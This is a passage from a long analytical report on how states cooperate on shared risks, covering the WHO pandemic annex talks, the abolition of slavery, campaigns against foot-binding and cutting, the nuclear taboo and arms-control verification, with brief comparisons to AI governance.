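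Both models include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, permanent identifiers that show where each sample came from, and legally binding contracts. They differ on when the contracts should apply and how much the contracts should settle in advance. In December 2025 more than 80 developing countries submitted draft contracts that would attach obligations from the start. Buder reports that the EU and other rich countries fear such contracts would slow research, burden small companies and lead users to avoid the system. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised the other side's approach as "transactional".

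A numerical example shows why neither side wants to go first. Suppose that a country loses 1 by sharing a new virus, perhaps because others restrict travel from it, and that the sample is worth 10 to a rich country with a vaccine industry. If the rich country later hands over some of the vaccine, it gives up 4 and the provider gains 6, for a net gain of 5 to the provider and 6 to the rich country. But once the rich country has the sample, it does better to keep the vaccine. A provider that expects to lose 1 this way doesn't share the virus, so both countries get nothing.

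A contract with a penalty above 4 would solve the problem if someone could enforce it. Developing countries therefore want the contracts before they accept a duty to share. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Pakistan, which spoke for one of the WHO's regions in November, as saying that countries "will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), from an advocacy group that supports developing countries, reports that a delegate from another of these countries said they cannot accept an obligation to share as long as rich countries object to contracts and to benefits in the early stages of an outbreak.

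Rich countries have the opposite worry, that they could promise vaccines and still receive the samples late. Many people might die because of a few weeks' delay. Some rich countries want states to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, but other states want to assess the risk first. Once a virus has crossed several borders, a company needs only one country to publish the sequence, so a country's refusal to share it has little effect unless many others also refuse.

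Influenza offers a precedent for sharing virus samples in return for vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu to the WHO's laboratories after an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to make a vaccine that Indonesia did not expect to be able to afford. Four years later, WHO members agreed on a framework for sharing flu viruses with pandemic potential. Manufacturers that use the WHO's flu network sign contracts in advance, promising a share of any pandemic vaccine they make or other help. This shows that states can agree on such an exchange and that companies will sign. There has been no flu pandemic since, so it is not known whether governments would let the doses leave the countries where they are made.

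Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026, and the assembly gave them another year. It also told them to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO", which makes a purely voluntary system less likely. In September, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the opening session called for such contracts.

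The session of 2–13 November ended without an annex. Its Brazilian co-chair reported significant progress on access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), and three more sessions are due in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms the aim to put the annex to the assembly in May 2027. Even if the assembly adopts the annex then, the agreement will not come into force until 60 countries ratify it.

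### States that have left the WHO

The United States will probably not be one of them. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced the country's departure on 22 January 2026 and blamed the WHO's handling of COVID-19 and failure to reform. Argentina says it left on 17 March. In October the United States, Argentina and Israel voted against a UN declaration on pandemics that 153 states supported, as Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026) reported.

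The legal position is less clear, because the WHO's constitution has no rule for leaving. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw after a year's notice, provided it paid its dues. It has not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, and an American official denied that it had to pay them, according to the Associated Press's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. The legal scholars Lawrence Gostin and Sam Halabi argue in Al-Ittihad's *«الصحة العالمية» وسياسة «الباب المفتوح»* (2026) that both countries are still legally members.

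In May the assembly merely "noted" Argentina's letter and decided that no further action was desirable. La Nación's *Ninguna otra medida* (2026) reported that members had struck out wording in an earlier draft that would have recognised the withdrawal. The assembly used the same formula in 1950, after the Soviet Union and several of its allies walked out. TAG24's *Argentina takes another big step in WHO withdrawal* notes that when these countries returned, they paid only a token amount for the years they had missed. The Soviet Union came back in the mid-1950s, shortly before it proposed the smallpox campaign.

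For now, the American absence also affects the bargain over pathogens. The United States has sought its own health agreements with African governments, which include terms for sharing samples. If enough countries accept, American companies will need the WHO's system less, and African states will find it harder to hold out for contracts.

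## Moral norms that spread across societies

Unlike the fight against smallpox, Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade mostly helped people elsewhere, and it made Britain poorer. That makes it an obvious case to study for anyone who hopes moral conviction can move states to act against their interests.

### From a British campaign to a worldwide ban

By the middle of the 18th century most Britons thought slavery was wrong, but almost nobody was trying to end it. In 1787 twelve men in London, most of them Quakers, formed a committee to campaign against the slave trade. They gathered evidence and petitions, and many families stopped buying slave-grown sugar. Parliament rejected several motions before it banned the British slave trade in 1807.

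| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1791 | Slaves revolt in the French colony that becomes independent Haiti in 1804 |
| 1807 | Britain bans its slave trade, and the United States bans imports of slaves from 1808 |
| 1833 | Britain votes to free the slaves in most of its colonies |
| 1848 | France frees the slaves in its colonies |
| 1850 | Brazil begins to enforce its ban on imports |
| 1865 | The United States abolishes slavery at the end of its civil war |
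| 1867 | The slave trade to Cuba ends |
| 1888 | Brazil becomes the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery |
| 1926 | Members of the League of Nations sign a treaty against slavery |
| 1981 | Mauritania becomes the last country to abolish slavery |

No country's law now allows one person to own another, but forced labour continues. The International Labour Organization estimated that it affected about 28 million people in 2021.

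British campaigners had expected other countries to follow Britain quickly in banning the slave trade. Yet traders shipped an average of 525,000 slaves a decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850, according to the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*. The Americas had imported 771,000 in the 1790s, when the trade was near its peak. If one state banned the trade, slavers could sail under another state's flag. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar weakness, because production could move to countries without emissions targets.

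### What the campaign cost Britain

Britain had more to lose from ending the slave trade than any other country. Its ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape estimated its average annual loss between 1808 and 1867.

| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
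| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, courts and diplomacy | 0.05% |

They put the total at 1.78 percent, but the items add up to 1.95 percent. The difference equals the exports to West Africa, which they may have left out to avoid counting the supplies to slave traders twice. Rich countries' development aid averaged 0.23 percent of national income between 1975 and 1996, excluding aid that recipients must spend on the donor's goods.

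Most of the estimated cost is lost business, so the estimate depends on how much Britain would have traded if it had kept the slave trade and slavery. Owners could also earn something by moving their ships and money into other businesses. But the damage to British sugar growers is hard to dispute. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in rival slave economies. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly of disease off West Africa.

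Many supporters of abolishing the slave trade knew they would lose money if it ended. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

### Force, revolt and war

Britain persuaded, paid or pressed other states to sign treaties that let its navy search their merchant ships for slaves. Joint courts decided whether to free the people on board. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, calls such treaties a "lynchpin" of the campaign against the slave trade. The patrols caught a small part of the trade, freeing roughly 150,000 people, while traders shipped about 2.1 million across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850 alone.

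The navy achieved more by threatening governments. In 1839 Parliament authorised it to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1845 Parliament did the same for Brazilian ships. In 1850 British warships attacked slavers inside Brazilian harbours. Brazil then began to enforce its own ban on the slave trade, and the number of enslaved people it imported fell from more than 50,000 a year to almost none by 1852. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the Atlantic slave trade.

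Britain was much more careful with strong states. When searches angered the French public, Britain agreed in 1845 to suspend its search treaty with France. The United States did almost nothing to stop slavers from using its flag until 1862. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* is sceptical about the military side of the campaign and urges liberals to use force sparingly, but warns that the alternatives are not easy either.

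Ending slavery itself took even more violence, and none of the largest slave societies in the Americas gave it up through moral persuasion alone. In Haiti, the slaves freed themselves and then defeated the army Napoleon sent to re-enslave them. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of slaves revolted in 1831, which helped convince Parliament that slavery was too dangerous to keep. In the United States, abolition followed a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

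### Economic decline or moral conviction

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain abolished the slave trade when it was no longer profitable. On his account, the sugar colonies declined after American independence, and industrialists came to see the planters' protected market as an obstacle to free trade.

The historian Seymour Drescher attacked this account in *Econocide* (1977), whose title compares abolition to economic suicide. The British West Indies' share of Britain's trade was growing, and it peaked at 21 percent in 1803–1807, just as Parliament was voting to cut off their supply of slaves. Kaufmann and Pape call the theory of decline discredited. A weaker version survives in the work of the historian David Ryden, who has argued that a glut of sugar and falling prices just before 1807 left the planters less able to resist.

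Economic interests shaped abolitionists' tactics. In 1806 they got Parliament to stop British traders from supplying slaves to foreign and newly captured colonies, partly by presenting this as a way to hurt France in the war. But interest poorly explains the sixty years that followed. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the researchers Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons.

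People had condemned slavery for generations without acting against it. The historian Christopher Brown, in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, describes a gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it. In his book *Moral Capital* (2006), he argued that the American Revolution helped close that gap. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about slavery, and after Britain lost the colonies, Britons who wanted to restore its reputation could do so by opposing the slave trade.

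Kaufmann and Pape give more weight to religion and party politics. The core of the movement came from Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as one of several national sins that put English souls at risk. Their three largest churches included only about 3.5 percent of English adults in 1807 and 6 percent by the mid-1830s. This committed minority was far below the tipping point in most experiments, but it didn't need to convert everyone else because British parties were closely matched, and more than once a government needed its votes.

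The paper also suggests that the lack of foreign help may have made the British more determined. People who share a burden tend to ask whether they are doing more than their share, while people who act alone can take pride in setting an example. Conditional cooperators contribute less when others don't contribute, so this motive probably requires a cause that people care about for its own sake.

### Whether abolition was bound to happen

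The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. Slavery had existed in most civilisations and was still profitable when Britain turned against it. The campaign that ended it relied on particular people and on political luck, and most other countries abolished it only under British pressure or influence. He thought that if the campaign had failed, legal slavery might still have existed on a large scale in a world with modern technology.

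The Netherlands offers some support for this view. It was a rich trading country with a large literate public, but it hardly had an abolitionist movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. In the 20th century, industrial states could still make use of forced labour, as Nazi Germany did with millions of foreigners and the Soviet Union did with its prisoners.

The spread of abolition may not have depended on the British campaign. Vermont banned slavery in 1777 and Pennsylvania began to phase it out in 1780, before the London abolition committee existed. The slaves of Haiti wanted their freedom regardless of any British campaign. European states were abolishing serfdom in the same period, which suggests a broader cause. The historian Thomas Haskell thought it was the market economy, because people who make contracts with strangers learn to think about the distant effects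 of what they do. If so, another commercial society would probably have produced abolitionists eventually, though the Dutch were slow to do so.

These examples are not independent. Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic exchanged pamphlets and ideas, so Pennsylvania's early laws and the British campaign shared some roots. Even so, the examples suggest that luck is more likely to have decided when slavery ended, and how many people it harmed first, than whether it ended at all. Nobody can settle the question, because there is only one history to observe.

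### Foot-binding and the marriage market

Foot-binding fits tipping-point models better than abolition does. From about the 11th century, Chinese families bent young girls' toes under the sole and wrapped their feet tightly for years, so the feet grew to only about four inches long. Many women could barely walk. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish the custom with severe penalties in 1665 but failed completely.

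In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Mackie (1996) explained footbinding as a convention of the marriage market. Parents bound their daughters' feet because they believed no respectable family would otherwise accept the girls as wives.

A small model of the marriage market shows how reformers could change such a custom. Suppose a marriage is worth 10 to a family and binding a daughter's feet lowers its payoff by 4. Families meet at random, and a match leads to marriage only if both follow the same practice. When all the others bind, a family that binds gets 6 and a family that doesn't gets nothing. If a share *x* of families has stopped, binding is worth 10(1 − *x*) − 4 and not binding is worth 10*x*, so a family does better by not binding when *x* is above 30 percent.

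Reformers used two methods that make sense in this model. They taught that foot-binding was harmful and that the rest of the world did without it. If that raises the harm parents see in binding from 4 to 8, the tipping point falls to 10 percent. They also formed associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Member families no longer had to rely on random meetings to find others like themselves. An association therefore needed only enough families to give their children a reasonable choice of partners, and each new family improved that choice.

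Missionaries founded the first society against foot binding in 1874, and a Chinese one founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Mackie cites figures from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing. The share of women there with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These dates must be the women's birth years, since many women with bound feet in 1899 were still alive twenty years later. Even so, families there abandoned a centuries-old custom within about a generation. *What led to the demise of foot binding* reports that the share of adult women with bound feet in Taiwan fell from 68 percent in 1905 to 11 percent in 1920, but there the Japanese colonial government contributed to the decline by banning the practice in 1915.

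China had about 400 million people, so the anti-footbinding societies' 300,000 members were fewer than one in a thousand. The societies could have tipped some local marriage markets away from footbinding, and those markets might then have tipped neighbouring ones. It is less clear that the societies reached villages far from the cities and the coast, where footbinding lasted longest.

### The value of girls' work

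In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, the anthropologists Bossen and Gates offer a different explanation of footbinding, based on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women in rural China. Spinning and weaving brought in money, and a girl with bound feet sat still and worked. On this account, footbinding ended when factory cloth made her work worthless. CNN (2017) reported Bossen and Gates's finding that the practice lasted longest where making cloth at home still paid.

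*Economic correlates of footbinding* draws on a larger set of interviews, with more than 7,600 women in 12 inland provinces. Girls who did handicraft work, especially for sale, were more likely to have had bound feet. Girls who knew that the government prohibited binding were as likely to have had bound feet as girls who didn't. The paper also cites earlier research which found that women with bound feet were no more likely than other women to marry, or to marry into a richer family.

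That last result counts only somewhat against Mackie's account. Parents acted on what they believed, and most of the women still believed that binding led to a better marriage. The interviews also cover the last generation with bound feet, when the convention was already breaking down and the penalty for ignoring it may have disappeared. They include hardly any women from educated families or from the cities, where the campaigns were strongest.

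The two explanations can both be true. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, find in historical records that foot-binding was more common where men had more chance to rise in society, which increased competition for good husbands, and less common where losing women's labour would have cost families more. In the small model, factory cloth would have the same effect as the reformers' teaching, because a family that no longer profits from a daughter's spinning has less reason to bind her feet. The pledge would then be the final trigger, so a campaign that copied it without the economic change might achieve much less.

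### A test in Sudan

Mackie proposed using public pledges against female genital cutting, in which people remove or injure part of a girl's genitals for non-medical reasons. In 1998, Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had meanwhile come up with the same idea on their own. Development agencies later spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that ended in public declarations.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, tested the theory behind these programmes in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Their small marriage model implies that among families who intermarry, nearly all or nearly none will end up cutting, since any mixture is unstable.

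Parents know that officials disapprove of cutting, so their answers were unreliable. The researchers used a local custom instead. Families in Gezira put henna on a girl's feet when they have her cut, usually in the summer before she starts school, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls entering primary school, and doctors asked each girl whether she had been cut.

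In one community, the rate of cutting was 100 percent. The other 44 had rates between 0 and 100 percent, with no gap separating high rates from low ones. Families that cut their daughters often lived next door to families that did not.

A community might contain two separate marriage markets, each with its own norm about cutting girls. To check this, the researchers gave 2,260 adults a test of unconscious associations, which measured how quickly they linked pictures of cut and uncut girls with good or bad words. Two rival norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one, both overall and within each community.

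The findings, published in *Science* as *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, rule out the simple explanation that every family keeps cutting because every other family does. Marriage prospects may still matter, since in every community some families said they would refuse a match because of the other family's practice. And if families care about conformity to different degrees, a group can settle at a mixed rate of cutting even though people influence one another, as in models where thresholds vary.

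A programme's public declaration may only bring together families who had already decided to stop cutting, according to the University of Zurich. The study did not test this, and Efferson told the journalist Dewedar that it could not show whether one intervention worked better than another. Thousands of communities in Senegal have made declarations, but the share of women there who have undergone cutting fell only from about 28 percent in 2005 to about 25 percent in 2019. Part of the slow decline is unavoidable, because the figure includes women who were cut decades ago.

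### How norms spread between states

States can also copy one another's norms. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a successful norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt it. Then the norm cascades, as other governments adopt it to gain legitimacy, to fit in or to be well thought of. Finally, people internalise it and stop arguing about it.

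Women's right to vote is one example of a moral norm that spread across societies. Campaigners in the United States demanded it at a convention in Seneca Falls in 1848. New Zealand was the first country to grant it, in 1893, and by 1930 twenty states had done so, about a third of those that existed then. All of them acted under strong pressure from women's organisations at home. Over the next twenty years 48 more states followed, some without such pressure.

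Finnemore and Sikkink concluded that a norm rarely tips before a third of states have adopted it, and that which states adopt it also matters. They admitted that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or could predict when they would. The jump in women's suffrage after 1930 also has other causes. The Second World War led to new constitutions in France, Italy and American-occupied Japan, and newly independent countries such as India gave women the vote from the start.

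Abolition fits the three stages less well. Kaufmann and Pape found that foreign campaigners had almost no influence on Britain, and that links with France hurt the British movement. Other states then gave up the slave trade partly because Britain forced them to. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) dates a growing international consensus against slavery to the mid-1840s, nearly forty years after the British ban, and describes a network of treaties backed by military force if necessary.

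### How far the analogy goes

These changes differ in ways that matter for global risks.

| Change | Time taken | Loss to those who moved first | Visibility of breaches | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic slave trade | 60 years after the British ban | Large | Fairly high, but slavers changed flags | Essential against weaker states |
| Foot-binding | About a generation in some places, much longer in others | Feared loss of marriage partners, which pledges reduced | High | Bans and fines, with mixed results |
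| Women's suffrage | About a century | Little or none for a state | Complete, since the law is public | Rare |

Moral changes needed the least coercion when early adopters could protect themselves. A country that let women vote lost nothing if its neighbours refused, so suffrage had no free riders. Cutting emissions is more like giving up the slave trade, because other countries can take over the business. Slowing down work on AI could be harder still. Losing its lead in sugar never threatened Britain's safety, but a state that believes AI will decide the balance of military power may fear that slowing down would put it in danger.

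Britain could also coerce others because it had by far the strongest navy, yet it still gave way to France and put up with the United States. No state today could force the other great powers to cut emissions or stop an AI project without risking war. Trade penalties are milder, but they too work best against countries that need access to the market of the state imposing them.

Breaches of the older norms, such as those against foot-binding and the slave trade, were easy to see. Satellites and fuel records reveal much of a country's emissions, but computers doing dangerous AI work look the same from the outside as computers doing harmless work.

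The kind of harm may also matter. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that campaigns do best when they oppose bodily harm to innocent people and when the chain from cause to victim is short. The campaign against the slave trade met both conditions. Emissions harm people through a long chain of causes, and the worst harm people fear from AI has not happened.

The most serious difference is time. Even the fastest of these changes took around twenty years, while AI companies release more capable systems every few months. A norm that spreads as slowly as women's suffrage did could still help with the climate late in this century, but it would come too late to govern the AI systems that companies are building now.

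### The campaigns that failed

All of these norms took hold, at least in most places, and people rarely write about the ones that failed. Studying only successes can make a useless tactic look effective. Suppose 10 of 100 moral campaigns succeeded, and 8 of those 10 and 72 of the 90 failures used public pledges. Pledges made no difference, since 80 percent of both groups used them, but someone who looked only at the successes would conclude that pledges were a key to success.

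The temperance movement, which wanted people to give up alcohol, shows that this danger is real. It was large, international and well organised, and many of its leaders also campaigned against slavery or for women's suffrage. Finland banned alcohol in 1919 and the United States in 1920, but both had repealed their bans by 1933, and the norm never spread to most of the world. The missionaries who founded the first society against foot-binding had copied their pledge from temperance campaigners, so the same technique was used in this failure and in one of the fastest successes on record.

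Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that temperance failed because it was not about equality or protecting vulnerable people from harm. But temperance campaigners talked constantly about drunken men who beat their wives and let their children go hungry. It is easy to find a reason for a failure after the fact, so a better test would list the moral campaigns of a period before looking at how they ended.

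Campaigners can also spread norms that later generations find appalling. In the early 20th century, many scientists and social reformers supported eugenics, and around 30 American states passed laws allowing doctors to sterilise people without their consent. That movement, too, had committed leaders, respectable early adopters and rapid imitation across borders.

The British campaign has the same problem in an extreme form, because Kaufmann and Pape chose it as the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history, and they knew of only one case that clearly met their definition. The campaign shows that a state can bear a heavy cost for a moral cause for sixty years, but they concluded that states almost never do.

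## Weapons and technologies that states have held back

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Nine states now have such weapons. The United States lost a long war in Vietnam without using them, as did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. A government that holds back a weapon may only be protecting itself, whereas Britain gave up the slave trade mainly for the sake of other people.

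### Taboo or deterrence

The usual explanation for why states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 is deterrence: a state that uses them can expect to be bombed in return. Tannenwald (1999) called this explanation "either wrong or incomplete" and argued that leaders had also come to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate. Tannenwald's later book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, examined four occasions when American leaders considered using them: against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the Gulf War of 1991. They used them only against Japan, although North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons either.

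Deterrence may explain some of these cases. The Soviet Union had the bomb from 1949 and might have retaliated on behalf of its allies in Korea or Vietnam. Soviet retaliation was very unlikely in 1991, but the United States could defeat Iraq easily without nuclear weapons. Complaints from officials are better evidence that a taboo restrained them. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that the taboo on using atomic weapons had to be destroyed, which he would hardly have said if it had no effect.

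In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald attributes the growth of the taboo partly to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons and partly to Cold War power politics. Tannenwald also notes that a rationalist could explain the taboo as a convention that suits the nuclear states themselves, since the weapons are uniquely destructive and nobody can defend against them. The economist Thomas Schelling stressed that the line between nuclear and other weapons is easy to see, so everyone would know if a state crossed it. The taboo therefore avoids the slow detection that weakens other agreements.

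Survey experiments suggest that the American public does not feel bound by a taboo against using nuclear weapons. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) asked people to choose between nuclear and conventional strikes on a terrorist laboratory that was developing a nuclear bomb. When both would work equally well, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. The paper concludes that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judge them mainly by their military usefulness.

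*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) gave Americans a hypothetical choice like the one President Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, Iran has started a war that has killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president can order an invasion, which would probably kill another 20,000 according to War on the Rocks, or use a nuclear weapon to force a surrender. Just over 59 percent of respondents said they would support a nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 Iranian civilians or 2 million, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Adding a diplomatic option reduced support more than raising the death toll did. When respondents could also choose a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader with a purely spiritual role, 41 percent chose the deal and 40 percent the nuclear strike, as War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About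 Going to (Nuclear) War* reported.

Foreign opinion may not restrain a government much either. Schwartz (2024) quotes a 1950 American policy document that predicted people abroad would object to an American nuclear attack more than Americans would. But in surveys described in Lawfare, people in the United States and India were no less likely to support a nuclear attack by an allied or partner country than one by their own. Between 37 and 54 percent supported such an attack.

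None of the targets in those surveys could strike back with nuclear weapons, and answering a questionnaire is very different from ordering a nuclear strike. The results show that voters might not stop a president who wanted to use the bomb, but they reveal little about why presidents have not wanted to. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the survey research "theoretically problematic" and argues that this limits what the research can explain about non-use. The reason for restraint matters if armies acquire small, precise warheads, because a leader who holds back only to avoid killing civilians might use one, while a leader who fears ending the convention of non-use would not.

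*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments, run since 2019 with versions of the Iran scenario, in which attitudes toward nuclear use depended heavily on the situation and the person. It warns against assuming that leaders will avoid using the bomb in a deep crisis. Nuclear weapons have gone unused in war for eighty years, but few crises in that time made using them look attractive, and luck played some part.

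### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and more than sixty years later nine do. About thirty states have at least explored developing them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

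Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will work towards disarmament. For many members this is a stag hunt, because they would rather do without the bomb as long as their neighbours do too. Argentina and Brazil both had secretive nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants.

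It is hard to say how much of the restraint is due to the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left before it tested a bomb, so the states that most wanted nuclear weapons were not bound by it. The United States also protected allies that might otherwise have built their own, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes. Both depended on American protection, so the pressure was hard to resist. Kennedy also meant his figure as a warning, to win support for measures that would limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

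### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money if they all built fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the risk of cheating does not fully explain why they rarely agree to do so, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors may also learn things that would help their own country win a war.

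A simplified version of their model shows how this can make agreement impossible. Suppose a state gains 10 if it secretly builds a banned weapon and loses 4 if the other side catches it first. It will comply only if the chance of getting caught is at least 71 percent. If spies and satellites would catch it 80 percent of the time, the two sides don't need inspectors. If they would catch it only 40 percent of the time, inspections have to raise that chance by at least 31 percentage points.

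Suppose that every ten points of extra detection also reveal secrets worth 1 to the inspecting state. Inspections good enough to deter cheating then reveal secrets worth 3.1. If the agreement is worth only 2 to the inspecting state, it does better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. The other state can foresee this and refuses to admit inspectors. If every ten points revealed secrets worth only 0.5, the total would be about 1.6 and the agreement could hold.

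If the inspected state had no secrets to protect, the two sides could reach an agreement however tempting it was to cheat, even if they did not trust each other or want the same things. If the banned weapon were worth 100 instead of 10, a detection rate of just over 96 percent would be enough to deter cheating, and the state would have no reason to refuse inspections that thorough.

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on negotiations from three periods.

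| What the negotiators wanted to limit | What rivals could see from outside | What inspectors might expose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Nearly all construction | No inspectors needed | Limits without inspections |
| Armies and aircraft, same period | Little, since civilian factories could switch to military aircraft | Britain's weak defences | No limits |
| Missiles in fixed silos, 1972 | Most of them, by satellite | No inspectors needed | Limits without inspections |
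| Mobile medium-range missiles, 1987 | Little | The design of other missiles | Ban with restricted inspections |
| Iraq's suspected weapons, 1991–2003 | Little | Saddam Hussein's security arrangements | No lasting agreement, then war |

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how better inspection methods can help states reach agreement. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators settled on narrower access and a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

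Iraq had given up its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The inspection problem may not have caused all of that spending, because some of these rivals might have kept arming even with perfect inspections. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible when one side wants stability and the other wants to overturn it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, also thinks the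 first thing to explain is why adversaries negotiate at all.

### The end of American and Russian limits

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that on-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

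That objection fits the inspection problem well, since information about nuclear bases is more dangerous when the country holding it is arming your enemy. But both governments said they were still keeping to the numerical limits, so the loss of inspections did not end the treaty.

The final obstacle was a disagreement about which countries a new treaty should cover. Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" and wanted its successor to include China. China refuses to join. It has more than 600 warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), while the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Russia wants any wider treaty to include Britain and France.

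Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister said the next day that there was no reason to expect negotiations soon. The three leaders could agree on non-use, which requires little of them, but not on limits to what they build.

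### Chemical and biological weapons

Chemical weapons killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, and in 1925 states agreed not to use them in war. During the Second World War the main powers did not use gas against one another on the battlefield, although they had large stocks. Deterrence explains part of this restraint, since Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against enemies that could not reply in kind. But the United States did not use it against Japanese troops in the Pacific in 1945, when Japan had little ability to retaliate. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone cannot account for such restraint. Gas was also less useful than it had once seemed, because trained soldiers had masks.

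Later treaties banned the possession of chemical and biological weapons as well as their use, but only one of them provides for inspections.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
| Members | 193 | Nearly 190 |
| Inspections | Regular visits, and short-notice visits if a member demands one | None |
| Permanent staff | About 500 | A handful |
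| Worst known breach | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme |

By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. American manufacturers feared losing exports and lobbied for the United States to ratify it. The restrictions thus encouraged membership, much as those in the Montreal Protocol did.

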